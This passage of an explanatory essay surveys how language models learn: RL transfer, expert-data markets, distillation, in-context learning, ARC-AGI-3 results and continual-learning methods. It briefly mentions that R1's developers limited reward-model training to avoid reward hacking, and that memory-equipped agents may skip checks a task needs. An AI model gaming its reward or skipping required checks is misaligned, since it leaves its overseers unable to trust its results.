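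The DeepSeek results suggest that language models apply their training to new problems better than the Atari agents did, but still have limits. *DeepSeekMath* used RL only on questions related to two English sets of mathematics problems, and the model improved on every mathematics test the team tried, including Chinese ones. RL on reasoning tasks also greatly improved R1's mathematics and programming, but brought only marginal gains on tests of general helpfulness. So practice seems to carry over to similar problems whose answers are checked in similar ways. A model trained to reconcile accounts would probably cope with an unfamiliar ledger, but there is less reason to expect it to get better at persuading a client to pay.

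Developers can also generate practice tasks by machine, since experts can't write thousands by hand for every field. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* recommends keeping scores on these tasks separate from scores on human-written tasks the model never practiced, because scores on the machine-made tasks are easy to inflate. If practice on machine-made tasks also raised scores on the human-written ones, it would save experts a lot of time.

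### The trade in expert data

Patel supports his claim about expert data with the size of the industry that supplies it. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, said in July 2026 that its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, says contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, or more than $4 million a day. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that would buy 40,000 hours of work a day, or about 5,000 full-time experts.

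Mercor raised another $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that a competitor, Handshake, increased its annualized revenue from AI training from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. The revenue figures are gross and include payments for grading and testing models as well as for demonstrations.

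Practice environments are a further expense. Building them is partly ordinary software engineering, and SemiAnalysis describes laboratories paying outside firms to copy existing websites for models to practice on. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter published by Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, environments at $1 billion a year would cost about a twelfth as much as computing.

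The spending shows that expert data is valuable, but not that models need a great deal of it per skill, as Patel claims. Laboratories might be buying a little data for each of very many skills, or paying for unusually careful work. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that careful work is worth paying for, though the company sells such tasks and has an interest in that conclusion. It estimates that 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480, and that five training runs bring this to $2,400 per task. Saving $50 by buying a badly written task would then be a false economy. Mechanize takes the figure of 64 from R1, but Guo and colleagues used 16, which reduces the cost to $120 per run and $600 in total, still far more than the $50 saved.

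### Why open models catch up quickly

Patel also sees the speed at which competitors catch up as a sign that data is important. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones. He reasons that competitors can collect training data by querying a leading model, a form of distillation, but can't copy its training tricks or architectural details this way, so catching up would be harder if those were driving progress.

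Distillation spreads abilities, sometimes unintentionally. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its training data contained many answers by OpenAI models, from which its own model may have learned indirectly. The company also used R1's reasoning to improve much smaller models.

But a leading model's outputs reflect everything that made it good. Suppose a laboratory finds a better training method and its model becomes excellent at contract law. A competitor can train on the model's legal answers and gain much of the improvement without learning about the method. Copying would be easy whether the improvement came from data or an algorithm, so the fact that competitors catch up quickly doesn't show which one drives progress.

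Training tricks also spread more easily than Patel assumes. DeepSeek, for example, published the formula for GRPO and the group sizes and learning rates it used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so a competitor could match the leader's earlier results on a smaller budget even without copying it. The four-month lag fits all of these explanations. Separating them would require giving one competitor the leader's outputs and another the leader's methods, then seeing which caught up faster.

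### Learning more from each judgment

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers ask people which of two responses is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide RL. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of human choices needed by selecting more informative pairs of responses.

The standard approach collects all the choices between the original model's responses before training starts. Asghari and colleagues instead updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, their system generated 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each pair a person would prefer. The system then collected a choice on the pair where these predictions differed most. For a prompt about a comment's sentiment, for example, it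 would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

A version of Gemma, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, matched one trained on 200,000 choices after training on fewer than 20,000. This large improvement came from a better training procedure on an existing transformer. But a larger model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices and judged the final results, so some of the gain might disappear with real raters. The predicted thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices is extrapolated from experiments with at most 200,000. The method also uses extra computing power to reduce human effort, since selecting the pairs for 20,000 choices requires generating 320,000 responses.

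On-policy distillation gets more from each attempt by using a stronger model as a teacher. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token. A 10,000-token answer then produces 10,000 corrections instead of one grade, and they address mistakes the student actually makes. *DeepSeekMath* tested the benefit of using a model's own current attempts, though without a teacher. The team fine-tuned a small model on correct answers from either its original version or its latest one. Both worked about equally well at first, but the latest version's answers worked much better later in training, when the model had changed more. On-policy distillation still needs a teacher that has the skill, so it can pass on an ability from relatively few attempts but can't supply one that no model has yet.

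Computing power may become a limit even if data does not. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that RL training must increase 10,000-fold to improve a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much computing on each answer. Epoch AI replies that this estimate rests on little data.

### Slow, costly and unclear feedback

R1 improved little at software engineering because checking each attempt took so long that the team did hardly any RL on it. That obstacle was mostly practical, and by June 2025, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) of SemiAnalysis were crediting RL with better and cheaper results on tests of real software work.

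Longer projects are harder to train for. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who remarked that one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog asks whether training a model for month-long work requires a practice environment that lasts a month. A simulated month can run quickly if it involves only software. But nobody can speed up a real customer's decision to renew a contract, and a model can learn from a simulated customer only what the simulation's designers know about customers.

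Unclear feedback causes a different problem. To score helpfulness, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. They used such preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. They consider large-scale RL an open problem for tasks that are hard to score reliably, such as writing. A detailed rubric can help if it captures what makes the work good, but people who can recognize a good strategy memo often can't list those qualities in advance.

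Real work also tends to allow only one attempt. A salesperson can't send the same client 16 versions of a proposal to see which ones succeed. With only one rollout, the group's mean score is that rollout's own score, so its advantage is zero and GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, whether or not the client signs. Methods that predict the expected score could learn from the single result, but a yes or no provides at most one bit.

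People in the same position learn much more than the result. In his essay on information, Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. Very little of her experience comes from whether the last one succeeded, and most comes from what she noticed along the way, which changed how she expects customers and employees to behave.

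## Learning within the context window

When a sales call ends in a refusal, reinforcement learning gets at most one bit of information from it. A model that still has the call in its context can use every word. It might notice that the client asked about delivery dates four times and begin its next message with delivery dates, without any change to its weights. A workplace's local knowledge often comes as a single example or correction, so employers need this kind of sample efficiency more than any other. Models have improved at it quickly. On the best-known test, they scored under 1% in March 2026, and by September the best one needed fewer actions than a typical successful human player.

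### How a model learns with fixed weights

A transformer's weights stay the same in use, but what it computes with them depends on the text. In each attention layer, the network turns every token into three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k_i of each earlier token, and gives that token a share of attention of

w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j),

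leaving out a scaling constant. The product q · k_i is large when the query and key match. The layer multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results and passes the sum on.

Suppose a prompt lists two suppliers with their account codes, "Dax: 4410, Orvo: 6120", and ends with "Dax:". The weights can't contain Dax's code because the suppliers are invented, but two attention layers are enough to find it in the prompt. In the first layer, each code picks up information about the name before it. In the second layer, the query from the last "Dax" matches the key of the code that followed the earlier "Dax", and the layer copies 4410 into the prediction. Researchers at Anthropic named this circuit an induction head in 2021. The following year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues there found that induction heads form during a short period early in pretraining, just as the model gets much better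 at using its context. They showed that the circuits cause this improvement in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Copying isn't enough when the model has to infer a rule. Suppose a firm books costs by shipping date, whereas nearly all firms use the invoice date. Pretraining has left the model 99% confident in the usual rule and has given the firm's rule a probability of 1%. If each worked example is nine times as probable under the firm's rule, then by Bayes' theorem the odds in its favor after n examples are

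(1/99) × 9^n.

After three examples the odds are about 7 to 1, or 88%. If the rule had started at one in a million, seven examples would have brought it to 83%. So a rule that starts out ten thousand times less likely needs only four more examples, as long as the model gives it some initial probability. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that language models learn from prompts in roughly this way, and proved it for artificial text generated from hidden rules.

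Examples in a prompt sometimes only help the model identify which familiar task the user wants. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones, and the models' accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant negative. This had little effect on small models' answers, but large models followed the reversed labels. Larger models therefore seem better able to override what they learned in training.

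A more disputed account is that the model carries out gradient descent inside its own computation. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how this could work for simple linear problems. Given examples x_i with answers y_i, a learner predicts each answer as w · x_i, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for a new x is then

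η Σ y_i (x_i · x).

This is attention without the exponentials, where x is the query, each x_i is a key and each y_i is a value. Small transformers trained on such problems learned nearly the same calculation.

Lingfeng Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that these networks had been trained only on such problems, often with simplified attention. In a Meta language model trained on ordinary text, they found that changing the order of the examples affected in-context learning and real gradient descent differently. The evidence for implicit gradient descent is therefore good for small networks built to test it but weak for the models people use.

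On either account, pretraining gives the model a second way of learning, which may need far fewer examples than pretraining itself. Researchers have to test it directly to find out how many it needs.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC puzzles

François Chollet proposed such a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it has had and how different the tasks are from that experience. If we leave out the averaging over tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

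generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Dorner's 1/S depends only on the number of samples. Chollet's formula also lowers the learner's score for what it knew beforehand, so a chess program that has played millions of games can play superbly and still have very little intelligence by this measure.

Nobody can measure these quantities for a person or a language model. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, instead tries to ensure that all test takers start with the same relevant knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist, and each has a different rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, people take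 about 30 seconds per puzzle. A puzzle in the 2025 sequel, ARC-AGI-2, takes about 300 seconds because it combines several rules.

For years this format was very hard for AI. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress even as they grew larger, until they began to reason at length before answering. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

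Some of that progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbering of colors, which the prompt had not mentioned. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as a sign that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. By Chollet's definition, all of this training is experience, so a high score is weaker evidence of intelligence.

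### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing games. The board changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

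To calibrate the test, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a center in San Francisco, where they made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A game could enter the test only if at least two people finished every level on their first attempt.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but most individual attempts failed. People made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and succeeded in 145 of them, or 42%.

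The score depends on the number of actions. For each level that the AI finishes, it gets

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the median for the people who finished that level. A model that beats the median earns a small bonus. Squaring makes waste expensive, so an AI that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25% rather than 50%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last, as in this made-up result:

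| Level | Median person's actions | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Adds to the game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3/15 | 5 points |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0 points |

The AI finishes four of the five levels and scores 32%. The final result is the average over all the games.

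Learning from few samples counts as sample efficiency only if the system also succeeds at the task. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that finished its list of things to learn in about 32 actions, while comparable systems needed 1,600 to 3,000. Arjmandi counts this as 50 to 94 times better sample efficiency, but the agent didn't solve a single level. It had misread the changes on the screen and built a consistent but false theory of the game.

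When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. The foundation stops an AI after five times as many actions as a human takes. Any level the AI finishes is therefore worth at least 4%, so a total of 0.5% means that the model finished almost no levels.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports an analysis of 160 attempts by the next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also stayed below 1%. They often identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its sixth move that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the bucket to reproduce a picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for *Breakout* and wasted its moves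 on the wrong theory. This is a weakness of relying on a prior, because if pretraining makes *Breakout* seem very likely, a few ambiguous observations won't be enough to rule it out.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two setups

Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2% in mid-2026. Unlike earlier models, it was in development after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a fairly conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt, one of the designers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single unusual game was weak evidence and that Opus 5 did better than its predecessor on Witness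 as a whole. Ning agreed that the gains were real, though far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better still. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. In a run with the second setup, it finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the human median, and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. That median excludes people who gave up on a level, so it is a higher bar than the average player's performance.

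In the simple platform game, an untrained agent needed about 4 million actions and people needed 3,000. Astra, which starts with everything it learned in pretraining, needed about half as many actions as people did in games that nobody had explained to it. AI can therefore need far more experience than people when it learns from scratch, yet need no more than they do when it learns within the context window. Astra was still more expensive, since its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

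The two setups differ in what the model retains. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, about 244 screens would fill a million-token context window, and neither setup can keep everything.

In the standard setup, Astra's written reply carries over to its next move but its private reasoning doesn't, so it has to write notes on whatever it needs to remember. Its notes were very compact, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning and condense older material when the conversation gets long. Both setups test how well a model learns, but in the standard one the model must also choose what to write down, while in the Provider Adapter its developer's software handles most of the remembering.

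In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the high score to the harness, the software around the model. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", well above its best result with the standard setup. Constantin also notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard setup.

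But the harness can't fully explain Astra's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning in a similar way. Astra therefore leads Sol by 62.7% to 7.8% without such a harness and by 99.9% to 38.3% with one.

Chollet considers it unfair to use software that contains knowledge about the test, but accepts general features available to every customer. Experience with hand-built software supports this distinction, since one such program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games, so Astra had to work out the rules itself.

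Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores of the last three models in this table, which the foundation released on December 4. The other scores date from earlier in the year:

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
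| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Software that can run offline is also catching up. In the foundation's competition, whose winning programs are open source, the best entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

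### From a short game to a job

Astra's result is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a new, closed environment from very few interactions. This removes one argument that such models can't do remote work, which is that they can't learn anything they haven't seen in training. However, the games are short, and people who finish one typically take about eight minutes. The games also respond at once, follow the same rules every time, and have a definite way to win. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

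A job produces far more to remember. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an employee hears and reads about 340,000 words, or roughly 450,000 tokens, in a month of 170 working hours. Aschenbrenner hoped that long contexts might solve onboarding, and a month of this material would fit in a context window of a million tokens. By the third month the total would exceed the window, even without counting everything on the employee's screen and the model's own reasoning. Even when the material fits, the model may not use it well.

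The standard setup may better show what happens after that, because when a session ends, a model usually keeps only what has been written down, unless developers move the lessons into its weights. The best models lost 30 to 48 percentage points when they had to rely on their own notes, even within a single game. This gives some support to Patel's saxophone argument, though the notes improved greatly in nine months.

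### Learning from tutorial videos

Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, tested notes that do outlast the session. They gave a system 48 YouTube videos, about 15 hours in total, on 12 chess openings. The model's weights never changed, and everything it learned went into a written textbook:

1. The system writes questions about moments in a video and keeps those that the model can't answer unaided.
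2. It drafts textbook chapters from the video's pictures and subtitles.
3. It tests the model with the textbook, rewrites the chapters behind its wrong answers, and keeps a revision only if the score improves.
4. When a new question arrives, the model reads the table of contents, picks up to three chapters and answers with those in its context.

The test had 110 multiple-choice questions from 24 other videos on the same openings. GPT-5.2 answered 37% correctly without help, 48% with a textbook made from 12 videos and 65% with one made from all 48. With search over the raw subtitles of all 48 videos, it still scored 37%, so the gain came from organizing the material. Other models could use the same textbook, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 48% to 72%. Letting Gemini see five chapters of the full textbook instead of three lowered its score to 66%.

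The method also worked for Photoshop, which is closer to office work. After 16 videos, a newer Gemini model correctly answered 50% of questions about unseen tutorials, up from 21%. Building a textbook with Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.38 per video, so an employer could afford to do this for a single team's procedures. Conventional training was too expensive for that in the earlier break-even example.

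Playing chess is harder than answering questions about it, though. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play 240 games against itself, giving only one side the textbook. The side with the textbook had the better position in 69% of games after three moves and in 62.5% after five. Over those five moves, it lost an average of 1.26 pawns' worth of advantage per move, compared with 1.63 without the textbook. The textbook helped somewhat, but GPT-5.2 still played poorly, much as Patel would expect.

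Zhao and colleagues also took the test themselves after watching 12, 24, 36 and 48 videos, without a chess engine or books. Their scores stayed above the model's, and a single good video was often enough for them to learn an opening, whereas the model was still improving with four videos per opening. The comparison was small, and they don't present it as representative. People who designed a chess test may also be unusually good at taking it. Still, the result suggests that people learn more than the model from each lesson when the knowledge has to last into a later session.

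## Training on experience after deployment

A model loses what it learned in context when the session ends, so a bookkeeper who corrected it twenty times on Monday has to make the same corrections on Tuesday. Praise has no lasting effect either, because developers do the training on feedback in big batches before release, as the news site Transformer explains. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

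Developers can carry a lesson into the next session by storing it as written notes, by keeping far more of the earlier sessions in the context, or by training the weights on it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses one definition for all of these. An agent has weights θ and a stored state s, such as a folder of notes. It learns from an experience e by computing

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e),

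where U is the learning method, and θ′ and s′ are the weights and state that the agent takes into its next task. Notes and longer contexts change s, while training changes θ.

### Notes and longer contexts

Keeping notes takes little computing power, and a user can read, correct or delete them. Repeatedly training the weights takes a lot of computing power, may damage general abilities and offers no reliable way to undo a mistake. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues for leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting all the learning into its memory.

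An agent with thousands of notes has to find the right one. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that records how it repaired one kind of error and looks up the note when a similar error appears. The agent has to decide which later tasks the note applies to. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) reports that agents with stored experience repeated less exploration, but that the experience could also lead them to skip checks the current task needed. For example, an agent that remembers a supplier's bank details from last month might pay an invoice without checking whether they have changed.

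A longer context avoids the problem of choosing what to write down, but attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the context. An employee who takes in 450,000 tokens a month reaches 5.4 million in a year. If a model kept all of them in its context, attention would take twelve times as much computation per token after twelve months as after one.

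Knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the context, and the model doesn't have to search for it. Training can also teach things that are hard to put into words, which was Patel's point about the saxophone. The main danger is that new training can destroy what the model already knows.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days a customer will take to pay. It has one weight for foreign customers and one for large invoices, and it adds the weights that apply. The model first trains on large foreign invoices, which take 60 days. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, so each ends up at 30.

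The firm then wins some small foreign orders, which customers pay for in 10 days. Training on these alone lowers the foreign weight to 10 but leaves the large-invoice weight at 30, because the new data contains no large invoices. The model now predicts 40 days for a large foreign invoice, even though customers still take 60 days to pay one.

Weights of 10 and 50 would have been right for both kinds of invoice, so the model could have learned the new task without forgetting the old one. It forgot because nothing in the new data penalized errors on the old task. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers and it lost that skill when they taught it to add 2.

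*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies a commercial case at Bosch. The company introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and its maintenance models had to learn each new one without getting worse at the older ones still in production. Methods designed to prevent forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning. This is good evidence that such methods can work on a narrow prediction task, but a language model has far more abilities to preserve.

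### Replay, adapters and distillation

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the invoice example, alternating between the two kinds of invoice brings the weights to 10 and 50. However, replay requires access to the old data. Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data to store it all and retrain on it repeatedly, and a firm that rents a language model usually has no access to the text the model was trained on.

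Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones fixed. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 131,000 entries of A and B, or 128 times fewer. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in use, though, it can still harm old abilities, and a second lesson trained into it can overwrite the first.

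Adapters also let a server process many customers' requests together, because the customers share one large set of weights. The server couldn't do this if every customer had a completely different set. For this reason, Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI progress, expects the first products sold as continual learning to update perhaps 1% of the weights or less.

Distillation can protect old abilities without the original training data. The developer has the old model answer ordinary prompts, then trains the updated model to keep giving similar answers. Distillation can also teach new material. In context distillation, the teacher is a model with useful information in its context, and the student is the same model without that information. The student learns to respond as if the information were in its context.

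How a model trains also affects how much it forgets. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that models forget less when they train on their own attempts, as in RL, than when they train on examples from elsewhere, which push a model further from its original behavior. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* that strong weight decay during pretraining leaves a model better able to learn later. The model with the lowest loss after pretraining was not always the best after further training, so a developer who wants a model to keep learning may have to accept a slightly worse model at first.

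### Turning past attempts into weights

In the best recent test of learning from experience, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, combined learning in context with context distillation. They used 749 software repair tasks, in which an agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code. Their method, experience distillation, works like this:

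1. The model attempts a task, sees whether a checker accepts the repair, and tries again with all its earlier attempts in the context. It gets up to ten tries.
2. The model then goes back through the record of a successful series of attempts. At each step, with a condensed version of the whole record in its context, it writes what it would do next.
3. Training makes those improved decisions more probable when the model doesn't have the whole record to consult.

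If h_t is the history up to step t and a′_t is the improved decision, training minimizes

−Σ_t log P(a′_t | h_t).

The model never carries out the improved decisions, so the second step requires no further attempts at the task.

In one task, a mapping program kept a filter switched on after the user clicked the "x" to remove it. The checker rejected five repairs and accepted the sixth. Before training, all ten of the model's fresh attempts failed, and after experience distillation all ten succeeded. Gou and colleagues chose this example for its sharp contrast, and the average results are less extreme:

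| Method | Attempts per task during learning | Past attempts in context when tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | No | 5.3% |
| Learning in context | About 53 | Yes | 76.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the records | About 53 | No | 8.0% |
| Experience distillation | About 53 | No | 51.4% |
| PPO, a standard RL method | 505 | No | 17.7% |

Including records of past attempts in the model's context raised its success rate by 71.1 percentage points. After the researchers removed the records, distillation preserved 46.1 points of this gain, or 65%. Plain fine-tuning preserved only 4% of the gain, probably because most of each record consists of failed repairs, and training the model to copy the record teaches it the mistakes along with the solution.

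Gou and colleagues used a small puzzle to show why RL needs so many attempts. The player presses three colored buttons in turn, and only one of the 18 possible sequences wins. A player who remembers which sequences failed needs at most 18 tries. But when one particular sequence was the winner, a model trained with GRPO never found it, even with groups of 256 attempts, because it kept choosing the colors it was already most likely to choose and scored zero every time.

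On six text-adventure games, experience distillation raised the average score from 18.5 to 43.8 out of 100 after about eight attempts per game. GRPO's best score was 29.9. The researchers report a 57-fold reduction in attempts, based on GRPO's full run of 448 attempts. But GRPO reached its best score after 240, so a fairer figure is about 31-fold.

The method saves attempts by using more computing power. When Gou and colleagues generated 16 sets of improved decisions from each coding record instead of one, the share of the gain that the student kept rose from 32% to 65%. They also tried having the teacher correct actions the student chose, as in on-policy distillation. In two games, this preserved only 9% and 0.4% of the gain, compared with 97% and 98% for the usual method. Without its past experience, the student rarely reached the situations where the teacher's advice would have helped.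 On-policy distillation may therefore be poor at adding new abilities, even though it is the training that best protects old ones.

### Repeating a task and doing a new one

The coding results cover only tasks that the model had already solved in at least one series of attempts, after more than one try. When Gou and colleagues then tested learning in context, the model could consult the record of a successful repair, so the 76.4% measures how often it could repeat a solution it had already found. This selection also makes the comparison with PPO too favorable to learning in context, because it leaves out every task on which repeated attempts in context had failed.

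Gou and colleagues also tested the distilled model on 494 coding tasks it had not practiced. Its success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%, so some of the training carried over, but the gain was less than a tenth of that on the practiced tasks. The model improved almost as much in code it had never worked on (4.2 percentage points) as it did on new kinds of task in familiar code (4.3 points). We would expect a software engineer who had already repaired several faults in a project to get a much larger advantage from knowing its code.

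In a further test, the model went through five rounds of practice and distillation on six games, and the researchers cleared its context after each round. Its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after only 20 attempts per game. This is encouraging because the gains built up in the weights. But every round included the same games, which works much like replay, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could move on to new tasks and still remember the old ones, as an employee must.

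### Test-time training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes models whose weights change as they read. Ordinary transformers can attend to all the earlier text, but these models could attend only to the last 8,000 tokens and had to store anything older in their weights.

After about every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a step of gradient descent to get better at predicting the text it has just read:

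new W = old W − η × average gradient over those tokens,

where η is the size of the step. The updates change only the feedforward layers, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others, and only those in the last quarter of the network. Next to each of these, the researchers put a second feedforward layer that doesn't change, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

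An ordinary model's weights are not well suited to this kind of learning, so Tandon and colleagues simulated the updates throughout training and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would predict well after being updated.

The researchers tested models with 3 billion parameters on books of up to 128,000 tokens. The self-updating model predicted the next token better than one with full attention, and processed a text of that length 2.7 times as fast. The updates seem to be responsible for the better predictions, because in a smaller model the changes to the network made almost no difference when the updates were switched off.

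The model was very bad at remembering exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the self-updating model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. When they hid an arbitrary number, the self-updating model found it 5% of the time and full attention 86%. A bookkeeper needs the exact account number, so this kind of memory would have to work alongside notes or ordinary attention. Training is also 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the pretraining.

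The model returns to its original weights for each new text, so the method, as tested, doesn't carry lessons from one session to the next. It is more like compressing the context than learning on the job. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies a similar method to a different problem, the model's failure to use evidence that is still in its context.

### Google's Nested Learning

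Behrouz and colleagues at Google update different parts of a network at different rates. In a normal transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feedforward layers never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds layers that update at intervals in between, such as every 512 or 2,000 tokens. The fast layers adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have stored. The slow layers keep information longer, so the model can use them to partly recover what the fast layers have lost.

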